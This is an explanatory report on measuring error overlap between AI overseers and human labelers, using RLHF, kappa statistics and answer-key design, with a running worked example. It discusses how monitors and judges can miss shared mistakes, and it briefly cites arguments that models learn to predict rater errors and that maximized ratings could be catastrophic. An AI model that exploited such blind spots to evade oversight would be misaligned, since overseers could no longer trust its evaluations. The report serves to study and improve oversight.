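# Measuring whether AI overseers inherit the same blind spots as their human labelers

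## Overseers, labelers and the errors they can share

Developers of AI systems need far more judgments of output quality than people can supply, so they leave much of the judging to other models, called overseers. An overseer may be a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score; an LLM judge, which is a large language model that follows written grading instructions; or a monitor, which checks another system's behavior and flags problems.

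Developers train or check most overseers using the judgments of people called labelers. If an overseer makes the same mistakes as its labelers, comparing its verdicts with theirs will not reveal those mistakes, because the verdicts agree. With the right data, researchers can measure how often this happens. Working out why is harder, because two judges can fail on the same items without either having learned from the other.

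### From human verdicts to a reward model

The standard way to train an overseer from human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

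In the second step, a labeler typically sees one prompt with two answers and marks which is better, often on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale has no option for a tie. Most projects then keep only the winner and discard the strength of the preference. Some also ask labelers to grade a single answer, for example from 1 to 5.

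The reward model learns from the recorded winners through the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the formula turns the difference between them into a predicted probability that a labeler will pick A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

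This is imitation training, which trains a model to predict labelers' judgments. The formula has no term for whether the preferred answer is true.

Once trained, the reward model scores answers in place of the labelers. Developers use its scores to train other models and to pick the best of several candidate answers. An LLM judge reads instructions, a question and one or more answers, then writes a verdict. It may not have been trained on these labelers' judgments, but its developers will usually want to know whether to trust it. They commonly check by comparing its verdicts with human ones, which makes the labelers the standard of comparison.

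In much of mathematics and programming, a short program can check the answer, and developers now train models directly on the result instead of relying on overseers that imitate people. Such overseers matter most where no program can check the answer, which is also where a mistake they share with their labelers is hardest to notice.

### Agreement and correctness

A labeler's preference for an answer does not make the answer correct. As Lambert points out, the winner of a comparison is only the better of the answers on offer, and sometimes all of them are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and cultural influence, and notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that learns to reward confidence in the same cases predicts its labelers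 better, so it scores better on its training objective.

The same gap appears when developers check an overseer. The usual measure is the human agreement score, the share of held-out items (items kept out of training) on which the overseer gives the same answer as the labelers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing automated judges, explains that when the human label is treated as the truth, the judge's estimated rates of correct and false approval describe its agreement with the annotator and may differ from its rates against the true answers. An auditor who knows the human error rates can correct for them, but the correction assumes that the judge's and the human's verdicts are independent given the true answer, which is false when they share mistakes.

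Seeing shared mistakes directly requires an answer key made without relying on the labelers under study. Suppose such a key exists for 1,000 answers. The labelers jointly mark each answer "correct" or "incorrect", and the overseer does the same. Comparing both verdicts with the key sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the labelers were right and whether the overseer was right.

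| Result against the answer key | Observed | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 680 |
| Only the labelers wrong | 110 | 170 |
| Only the overseer wrong | 60 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 30 |

The labelers are wrong on 200 answers and the overseer on 150, so the overseer is more accurate, at 85% against 80%. If their errors were independent, the overseer would also be wrong on 15% of the 200 answers the labelers got wrong, or 30 answers. It is wrong on 90. Error overlap is the extent to which two judges are wrong on the same items, and here it exceeds the chance level by 60 answers.

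Without an answer key, the 90 joint errors can't be distinguished from the 740 joint successes. There are only two possible verdicts, so judges who are both wrong agree, and the human agreement score is 83%. If the errors had been independent, two judges with the same accuracies would have agreed on only 71%. The extra overlap makes the overseer look more reliable without making it more accurate. Studying the 170 disagreements would show that the overseer was right in 110 of them, but it would not reveal any of the 90 joint errors.

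The excess could have several causes. The overseer may have inherited errors, repeating mistakes that its labelers made in the training data. Another possible cause is shared difficulty, meaning that some answers are hard to judge and everyone tends to get them wrong without any copying. The overseer may also have learned popular misconceptions during pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a vast body of mostly human text, and the labelers may have picked up the same misconceptions from the same culture.

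There is some reason to take this last possibility seriously. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of training data, and found that their values still differed systematically by base model. This means that a reward model's verdicts depend on more than its labels, although the differences found were in values, not errors of fact.

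Labelers who used an AI assistant may also have picked up mistakes from a model much like the overseer. The four counts cannot separate these causes, and the 60 extra joint errors may well have more than one.

### Random slips and systematic errors

Whether training passes on a human mistake depends a good deal on what kind of mistake it is. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research, where statisticians have long treated a recorded response as a true value plus an error. Applied to labeling, the error has three parts:

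error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the annotator + noise of the moment

Labeling errors can come from the item, the annotator or momentary noise. Even careful annotators can mislabel an ambiguous item such as "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Errors that come from the annotator tend to recur. In one illustration, someone without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. Momentary noise explains why an annotator might correctly accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then reject the claim on a second pass when tired or distracted. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three sources when they fitted an extended version of the model to a dataset in which several people judged how one sentence bears on another.

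The Venus mistake is a random slip, but the other two are systematic errors because they recur on a recognizable kind of item. A blind spot is a kind of item on which a judge is systematically wrong without noticing.

Adding labelers helps correct slips, but not errors that many labelers make in the same direction. If five labelers each err on 20% of items, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong on only about 6%. If all five hold the same misconception, the majority is wrong wherever the misconception applies, and fifty labelers who shared it would do no better. One person's quirk is systematic for that person, but in a large pool, labelers with different quirks can outvote them.

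Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how a bias shared by some raters affects preference labels. They hypothesize that distressing working conditions shift what raters prefer. They have not shown that this happens in RLHF, and their numbers are illustrative, but the calculation holds for any shared bias. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters who have become 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain style of answer. The pooled preference then shifts by 3 points, however many labels one collects. For two evenly matched answers, it moves from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits this exactly scores the favored answer about 0.12 points higher.

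That is very little for one pair, but it recurs in the same direction on every pair of that kind, and later training pushes the language model towards whatever scores higher.

Some human labeling error is systematic. Lambert's book lists biases in human preferences that can easily pass to the final model, including preferences for long answers, particular formatting, and answers that flatter the user or repeat the user's beliefs. The book also gives a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. By this rule, most human error would be harmless noise, but the rule only compares the two sources, so human data can still contain some bias.

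### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that training averages out human mistakes. *Transcendence* (2024) argues that a model that learns from many people is in effect taking a vote among them. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gives the winner of that vote, so scattered individual mistakes are outvoted. The paper's example is a chess model that plays better than the players whose games it learned from.

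Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that this depends on the sources' errors being uncorrelated. The benefit was large in their simulations, where they made the errors independent. They add that non-experts often share misconceptions, so real errors are seldom uncorrelated.

The other expectation is that a model learns any mistake it can predict. *AGI Ruin* (2022), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay on why advanced AI may be uncontrollable, says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings would therefore predict their errors too, and training searches for the best predictor. The essay goes on to argue that a powerful system that perfectly learned and maximized the ratings would cause human extinction. The claim about prediction, which is the part that matters for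 reward models and judges, does not depend on that conclusion.

Each expectation is correct for a different kind of labeler. As an idealized case, imagine two teams that each judge 80% of items correctly. The first team errs at random on one in five items of every kind. A model that learns the most likely verdict for each kind of item will be right on all of them. The second team is always wrong on one recognizable fifth of the items, such as confident answers that cite a source, and always right on the rest. A model that predicts this team perfectly repeats all of its errors, and if it gave the true answer on one of those items, training would push it back towards the team's answer. Label accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot predict the outcome from it alone.

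Real models are already pretrained when they learn from labels, which complicates the second case. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of strong models that learn from weaker supervisors, describes two possibilities. The strong model could simply imitate its supervisor, errors included, since it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. Or it may already understand the task well from pretraining, in which case the labels mainly indicate which task is wanted, and the model can be right where its supervisor was wrong.

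They tested this with small models as the supervisors, and they warn that this substitution may make the result look better than it would with human supervisors. A future model will probably have a clear internal representation of how people behave, including human mistakes, whereas the strong models they tested may have had no comparable representation of a small model's mistakes. Human errors could therefore be easier to imitate than the errors in their experiments.

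In the running example, the dispute is about the 200 answers the labelers got wrong. The overseer gets 110 of them right and 90 wrong. Training it to fit more labels of the same kind more closely should reduce its 90 errors if the labelers' mistakes mostly average out, but increase them, at the limit to all 200, if those mistakes are mostly predictable. A single count taken after training is compatible with either explanation.

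## Getting correct answers that do not come from the labelers

The four counts in the running example depend on an answer key. A majority vote among the labelers cannot serve as that key, even though it is the easiest one to get. It would make the labelers right on all 1,000 answers by definition, so the 90 answers that they and the overseer both got wrong would count as answers both got right. The 110 answers that only the overseer got right would count as overseer errors.

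More votes from the same pool of labelers help only with random mistakes. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a quality-control system that keeps asking reviewers whether a label is right and treats every approval as independent evidence. Suppose the system assumes that reviewers approve 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the label is correct by four, so five approvals multiply them by about 1,000. But if a shared bias, such as a liking for longer answers, makes reviewers as likely to approve this wrong label as a correct one, the five approvals provide no evidence that it is correct. Yang and colleagues prove that such a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

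### What ordinary labelers miss

Two studies from 2023 gave early evidence that labelers have blind spots that a vote among them would not correct. The models in these studies are long obsolete, but the findings are about people, who have changed less than models since then.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by models, while a second group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. In a regression, refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt said lowered it much less. The researchers also told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then carefully marked errors in a subset of the answers themselves and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors,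 especially when an answer sounded assertive.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves. One flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. When crowdworkers compared answers for accuracy, short correct answers earned an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors earned 955, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of comparisons. Annotators with master's degrees did better. Their overall ratings were 1029 for the correct answers and 832 for the flawed ones, which corresponds to a 76% win rate. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their figures are rough.

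Newer work shows that label quality depends heavily on who the labelers are. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students. Paying for self-described experts may therefore improve accuracy very little. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked minimally screened crowdworkers whether one text was factually consistent with another. Agreement among the workers was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement that low suggests noise more than a shared blind spot, so neither result replaces the 2023 studies as evidence of what labelers systematically overlook.

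### Where a key can come from

Tasks with checkable answers are the cheapest source, because a program can compare a number with the known solution or run a piece of code for almost nothing. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built part of *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for AI judges, this way. They sampled ten answers to each exam or mathematics question from a single model, then paired one that reached the known solution with one that did not. They discarded 20% of the questions because the answers were all right or all wrong. Experts then read the working behind the correct solutions, and the team removed 40% of the remaining samples because that working was flawed.

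That 40% shows how much a check of the final answer can miss. If the key counts an answer with bad reasoning as correct, a labeler who rejects it for that reasoning is marked wrong. The published solution may also be wrong. Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that developers often build benchmarks from earlier ones and copy the errors along with the labels. A borrowed key may even have originated with crowdworkers much like the labelers under study, so its origin is worth checking. Coverage is the larger limitation, because overlap measured on exam questions may not carry over to medical advice or essays, where no program can supply the key.

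Planting flaws makes an answer key possible for open-ended text. The designer takes a good answer, inserts an error and so knows which version is worse. Most of the work is checking the results. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write the flawed answers, but it sometimes left the flaw out, so they reviewed every answer by hand and edited where necessary. The method covers only the flaws that somebody thought to plant, and crude flaws reveal little about the subtler mistakes that current models make. The supposedly good version may also contain an error, or the manipulation may change more than intended. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write cautiously, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the team had to exclude the refusals from the main comparison.

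Expert adjudication works for almost anything a person can judge, but it is expensive. Yasunaga and colleagues paid $250 an hour and had three experts judge each item. At first the experts were unanimous about correctness on 61% of items. Revising the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions raised this to 75%, and a majority vote settled the rest. Agreement is lower in some fields. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), experts looking for wrong labels on medical images reached an agreement of 0.42, well below the customary threshold of 0.667.

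Discussion can raise agreement between experts. In Nahum and colleagues' study, two experts' agreement on 222 disputed items rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after they talked them through, although one expert can talk another into a mistake. Experts can also share the labelers' blind spots. In Wu and Aji's study, experts' judgments gave full-length correct answers an Elo rating of 1162 and full-length answers with one minor factual error a rating of 1137, equivalent to a 54% win rate for the correct answers. On errors of that kind, an expert answer key made under the same conditions would hardly be better than the crowd's. Experts need time and sources to check claims as well as better qualifications.

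They also need to work without seeing either verdict. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends constructing a new reference standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens. The annotators who corrected two logic datasets for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) likewise could not see the outputs of the models being evaluated.

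Outcomes observed later can be the most independent source of correct answers, because they need not involve anyone's opinion of the answer. For example, a forecast comes true or fails, and a software patch breaks something or doesn't. But outcomes take time to observe, and the overseer may no longer be in use by then. Many answers also never lead to an event that anyone records. Luck adds error too, since sound advice can turn out badly.

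Selection is harder to deal with, because outcomes often become visible only for answers that somebody approved and used. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) examines the same problem in health records, where the chance that someone verifies a case depends on how the algorithm classified it. Across 162 scenarios, an analysis that ignored this dependence put the share of true cases the algorithm caught 13 percentage points too high and its accuracy 22 points too low. Accounting for the known chance of verification removed nearly all the bias. This correction requires every kind of case to have some chance of verification, so it cannot recover the outcomes of rejected answers that nobody used.

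### Re-checking only the disagreements

The most common design flaw in these measurements is sending experts only the items on which the model and the labelers disagree, in order to save money.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell if a sentence argues for a position, against it, or neither. On 200 sentences about the minimum wage, GPT-4o disagreed with the human annotators on 31 and o3-mini on 35, for a total of 46 different sentences. The team reviewed all 46 and found that the annotators were wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 disagreements and 10 of o3-mini's 35.

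Crediting GPT-4o with those 13 would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues call that conclusion premature, because nobody knew whether the annotators had also made mistakes on the sentences where the model agreed with them. They guess that such mistakes are very rare, since agreed sentences are probably easier, but add that a guess isn't enough to justify an accuracy figure. If the annotators and GPT-4o were both wrong on only one in twenty of the 169 agreed sentences, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 87%, not 91%.

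In the running example, suppose a flawless expert reviews only the 170 disagreements. The table compares the result with the full key and with the labelers' vote.

| Result | Full answer key | Labelers' vote as key | Disagreements re-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 830 | 830 |
| Only the labelers wrong | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Only the overseer wrong | 60 | 170 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 0 | 0 |
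| Labelers' accuracy | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Overseer's accuracy | 85% | 83% | 94% |

All 90 joint errors are among the 830 answers that the expert never checks. The review correctly shows that the overseer is five points more accurate than the labelers, but it overstates both accuracies by nine points and shows no joint errors. At the error rates the review measures, chance would produce about seven, so the overseer and the labelers would appear to share fewer errors than expected by chance.

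Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of the more accurate judge's errors that disagreement exposes:

share exposed = 1 − (rate of joint errors) / (lower of the two error rates)

This arithmetic has been used for pairs of models that judge false claims, but it also works here. The overseer is wrong on 15% of answers, and the overseer and the other judge are both wrong on 9%, so their disagreements expose 40% of the overseer's errors. If their errors were independent, disagreements would expose 80%. Reviewing disagreements therefore works worst when the judges' errors overlap most.

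Medical statisticians have long known about this problem. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) formally defines discrepant analysis, in which investigators assume that two tests are right whenever they agree and use a third test to settle the rest. The FDA stated in its 2007 guidance that it knew of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy from discrepant analysis, even with a trustworthy third test, and that investigators must also check at least some of the cases on which the tests agree. Automated labelers can also agree on a wrong answer. In *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert overturned 12 of 400 product labels on which two automated labeling processes had agreed.

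### Using a language model to find label errors

Language models can search a dataset for wrong labels at a small fraction of the cost of experts. Nahum and colleagues combined predictions from four models and four prompts, then looked for labels that contradicted the result. Experts reviewed every contradiction in samples from four datasets and found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the original was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

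Using corrected labels as an answer key can hide mistakes that models share with the annotators. Nahum and colleagues kept an original label as correct wherever the models agreed with it, so any shared mistake stayed in the key. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% against the original labels to 83% against the corrected ones. The corrections may all be sound, but the 83% still includes shared mistakes as correct answers. An overseer similar to the error-finding models would also score too high, and its measured overlap with the labelers' mistakes would be too low.

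Peters, Hashemi and Rae had already warned in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (2023) that this kind of search can miss systematic errors that the model and the annotators share. They instead predicted which labels were wrong from signs such as the annotator's past error rate and the time spent on the task. They trained their predictor on corrections by experts who had helped write the labeling guidelines. It was only moderately accurate, but it did not depend on a model's own prediction of the correct label.

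Using a model from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations in two ways. With the first method, pairs of models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With the second, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Even a consensus among models can be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) lists 134 of 1,500 questions on which every model with a readable answer chose the same option and contradicted the official key. But when two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, against 26–27% by chance, so the models may share a mistake on some of the 134 questions.

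A model can also distort the answer key just by choosing which items people review. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) oversampled items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing labels, had people relabel them without seeing the model's output, and later tested Claude on the result. The paper acknowledges that this may be circular. Hiding the model's output keeps it from influencing the new labels, but the selection still leaves out errors that Claude shares with the original labelers.

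Models are safer as a source of possible errors for people to check. In *JuICE* (2026), a project on cultural mistakes in AI answers, two language models propose errors that the human annotators may have overlooked, and the annotators decide whether each is real. This can catch oversights, although an annotator with a misconception may reject a correct objection. Whatever the method, someone has to check a random sample of the items that the model did not flag. In Land's comparison, 81% of flagged benchmark items were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. The flagging worked well, but at that rate 10,000 unflagged items would still include 300 that were mislabeled or subjective.

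### Items with no single correct answer

Some of the items Land found had no single defensible answer, rather than a wrong label. If the answer key gives one anyway, a reasonable choice made by both the labelers and the overseer counts as a joint error.

It helps to separate correctness from preference at the start. Yasunaga and colleagues asked experts whether each answer was correct and, separately, which one was better. Pairs with exactly one correct answer tested correctness, while the rest could test only preference. Error overlap has a clear meaning for the correctness pairs, but a mismatch on a preference pair may just reflect a difference in taste.

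Judgments about emotion or morality need a looser standard. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu et al., 2025) calls a label reasonable if a person who would have chosen differently can still accept some reasoning that leads to it. An answer key can then list every reasonable label and count only the others as errors. When language models applied this test in the paper, they rejected combined labels more often than individual annotators' labels, which is another reason to distrust labels decided by vote. But if the goal is to measure how far the overseer's blind spots overlap with the labelers', people from outside the labeler pool should decide which labels are reasonable. A model would bring its own preconceptions, and the overseer may well share them.

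Even experts can reasonably disagree, as three did in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), where each made 1,050 annotations. The researchers therefore did not treat any expert's answer as the truth, and instead compared the experts' agreement with one another to the models' agreement with the median expert. This comparison shows whether a model is about as consistent with experts as they are with each other, but it does not count errors, so such items belong outside the four-way table.

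Checking where models disagree is an easy way to find candidates for this treatment. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed.

Dropping the ambiguous items would make the remaining set easier and could change the overlap. The FDA suggests calculating everything twice when some test results are neither positive nor negative, once counting the unclear results as positive and once as negative. The same approach works here. Suppose 30 of the 90 joint errors have two defensible answers. Counting them as errors leaves the overlap at 60 answers above chance, and counting them as correct reduces it to about 40.

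## Measuring overlap item by item

In the running example, the labelers and the overseer were both wrong on 90 answers, 60 more than we would expect from their accuracies alone. A longer test would change this excess even if their tendency to fail together stayed the same, so it needs scaling before anyone can compare it across overseers. There are several ways to scale it, each suited to a different question.

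### Error consistency

The most common measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare people with image-recognition models. It takes Cohen's kappa, an old measure of agreement between two raters, and applies it to whether each judge was right or wrong. The calculation has three steps:

1. The observed overlap is the share of items on which the judges were both right or both wrong. Here it is (740 + 90) / 1,000 = 0.83.
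2. The expected overlap is what independent judges with the same accuracies would reach. They would both be right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of items and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, which makes 0.71.
3. Kappa is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess the formula allows: (0.83 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.41.

A kappa of 0 means the two judges' errors are independent, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same items. A negative value means they tend to fail on different items. The correction for chance matters most when both judges are accurate. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two judges who are each right 95% of the time have an observed overlap of at least 90%, even if they never fail on the same item. In that case, kappa is about −0.05.

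Many papers on LLM judges also report a kappa, but they compute it on the verdicts themselves. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are correct and the labelers and the overseer each approve half. Chance agreement between their verdicts is then 0.50, and the same 83% agreement gives a kappa of 0.66 instead of 0.41. Kappa on verdicts needs no answer key. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used it to grade 54 LLM judges on 1,994 items with three human annotations each. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.801, and 27 of the judges earned the top grade, though under this procedure a judge could earn it partly by repeating people's mistakes.

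In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two LLM judges had about two-thirds of their errors in common, which was not visible from this kind of kappa. Individual judges agreed with human graders of riddle answers at 0.79 to 0.81, about the same as the 0.80 between two human graders.

### Jaccard overlap and conditional error rates

The Jaccard overlap is the number of items that both judges got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. In the example, it is 90 / 260, or 0.35. Independent judges with the same accuracies would share 30 errors out of 320, or 0.09.

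Jaccard overlap ignores the items that both judges got right, which can be an advantage. Adding 1,000 easy answers that both judges get right would leave it at 0.35 but raise kappa from 0.41 to 0.47. However, a Jaccard figure means little without the value expected if the judges' errors were independent, which depends on both error rates.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, report both the observed overlap and the overlap expected under independence for models that classify political texts. The five best setups of generative language models had an average pairwise overlap of 0.52 on one dataset of tweets, against 0.13 under independence, and 0.63 against 0.12 on a second dataset. A smaller model, which the researchers trained on human labels for each task, overlapped much less with the generative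 models, at 0.24 and 0.27. Human labels served as the answer key for both datasets, so these figures leave out any mistake that a model shared with the annotators.

Conditional error rates are easier to explain to someone deciding whether to rely on an overseer. The overseer is wrong on 90 of the 200 answers that the labelers got wrong, or 45%, and on 60 of the 800 that they got right, or 7.5%. If its errors were independent of the labelers' errors, both rates would be 15%. The overseer is six times as likely to be wrong where the labelers were wrong, although it gets more than half of those answers right.

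Of the overseer's 150 errors, the labelers also made 90, or 60%. The other 40% show up as disagreements between the overseer and the labelers.

| Statistic | Observed | If independent | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed overlap | 0.83 | 0.71 | How often do the two get the same result? |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.41 | 0 | How far does that exceed what their accuracies predict? |
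| Jaccard overlap | 0.35 | 0.09 | Of the items either got wrong, how many did both get wrong? |
| Overseer's error rate where labelers are wrong | 45% | 15% | How much help is the overseer where the labelers fail? |
| Overseer's error rate where labelers are right | 7.5% | 15% | How often does it add an error of its own? |
| Share of the overseer's errors that labelers share | 60% | 20% | How many of its errors would a comparison with the labelers miss? |

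All six treat verdicts only as right or wrong, so they don't account for which wrong answer a judge gave or how confident the judge was. A related measure called CAPA does account for confidence.

### Kappa as a rate of copying

A kappa of 0.41 has no obvious meaning in itself. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give it one with a simple model. For each item, the second judge either copies the first judge's result, right or wrong, or judges independently. The share of items on which it copies is the copy probability, and the model implies:

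kappa = copy probability × mismatch factor

If *a* is the first judge's accuracy and *b* the second's, the factor is:

mismatch factor = (1 − a² − (1 − a)²) / (1 − ab − (1 − a)(1 − b))

When the two accuracies are equal, the factor is 1 and kappa equals the copy probability. In the running example, with the labelers as the first judge, the factor is 0.32 / 0.29 = 1.10. Dividing the kappa of 0.41 by this factor gives a copy probability of 0.375.

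One can rebuild the whole table from that number. The overseer copies the labelers on 375 of the 1,000 answers, including 75 of their 200 errors. It judges the other 625 independently and gets 12% of them wrong. That adds 15 errors where the labelers were also wrong and 60 where they were right. The totals match the observed 90 joint errors and 60 errors that only the overseer made.

A quicker way to find the copy probability is to subtract the overseer's error rate when the labelers were right from its error rate when they were wrong, which gives 45% − 7.5% = 37.5%. This works because, in this model, the overseer's independent judgments are equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so any difference between the two rates must come from copying.

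"Copy" describes the pattern but doesn't explain it, because shared difficulty alone would give a positive copy probability. The formula also can't show who copied whom. If the labelers had copied the overseer, the same four counts would give a copy probability of 0.47.

### When one judge is much more accurate

Kappa can reach 1 only if both judges make the same number of errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann show that the observed overlap cannot exceed 1 minus the gap between the two accuracies. With accuracies of 80% and 85%, the overlap is at most 0.95, which limits kappa to (0.95 − 0.71) / 0.29 = 0.83. The overseer would reach that limit if all 150 of its errors were on answers that the labelers also got wrong.

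The limit falls quickly as the overseer improves. If the overseer is right on 99% of the answers and the labelers also made all ten of its errors, kappa is only 0.08. Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is 0 whenever the overseer makes no errors and the labelers make at least one. If neither makes any, kappa is undefined.

This matters when tracking overseers over time, because kappa can fall from one version to the next just because the new version is more accurate. That can happen even if the labelers also make every error that remains, so that comparing the overseer with them would miss them all. In the case of the ten errors, the percentage of the overseer's errors that the labelers also make would be 100%, so it makes sense to report that percentage beside kappa.

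Klein and colleagues recommend comparing models of different accuracy on a set of items of which the human judges got half right and half wrong. The mismatch factor is then always 1, and kappa equals the copy probability. In the running example, one could keep all 200 answers the labelers got wrong and draw 200 at random from the 800 they got right. On average, the results would change as follows.

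| Result | All 1,000 answers | Balanced set of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers' accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Overseer's accuracy | 85% | 74% |
| Observed overlap | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0.375 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Overseer's error rate where labelers are wrong | 45% | 45% |
| Overseer's error rate where labelers are right | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Share of the overseer's errors that labelers share | 60% | 86% |

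Balancing the set preserves only the two conditional error rates. The accuracies and the human agreement score should come from the original sample, because a balanced set doesn't represent the overseer's ordinary work. The items also have to be drawn at random within each group. Choosing harder questions until people fail half the time would balance the set too, but it would change the kind of item being tested, which could change the conditional rates.

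Balancing doesn't save much expert time, because someone must check the labelers' verdicts against the answer key to find which were wrong. A very accurate overseer would also have a small kappa even on a balanced set. The overseer with ten errors would score 0.05, but that score is now easy to interpret, because the overseer is wrong on 5% of the labelers' errors and on none of their correct verdicts.

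*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used balanced sets to compare image classifiers with the annotators who had labeled their training data. Its score is the average of how often one judge is right when the other is right and how often it is wrong when the other is wrong. In the running example, with the labelers as the reference, the score would be the average of 92.5% and 45%, or about 69%. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives the copy probability again.

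The annotators in that study were right on about 82% of images, and the classifiers on 84.5% to 90%. Classifiers resembled one another more than they resembled the annotators, even when they had learned from different annotators' labels. But most of the training methods were designed to resist wrong labels, so the result may not hold for a model trained simply to predict what labelers say.

### How many items it takes

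Kappa depends heavily on the joint errors, and there are usually few of them. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the test items:

1. Draw 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep the labelers' and the overseer's results for each item together.
2. Recalculate both accuracies, the expected overlap and kappa from this new sample.
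3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the kappas.

For the running example, the standard large-sample formula gives a range of about 0.34 to 0.49, and a bootstrap should give a similar one. With 400 items in the same proportions, the range would be about 0.30 to 0.53. Klein and colleagues' simulations also give intervals about 0.2 wide at 400 items, which is as large as many of the differences people want to detect.

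One suggested rule of thumb is to use at least 1,000 items per judge, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. In small tests of very accurate judges, some resamples will contain no errors by one judge. Kappa is 0 in those resamples, which lowers the estimate.

The 75% target is a general guide for getting stable estimates. It doesn't quite match the advice to use items that people get right half the time, which is meant for comparing models whose accuracies differ. For this report's purposes, the balanced design is also more precise. In the running example, 400 balanced items would estimate the copy probability to within about ±0.08, compared with ±0.11 for 400 items drawn at random.

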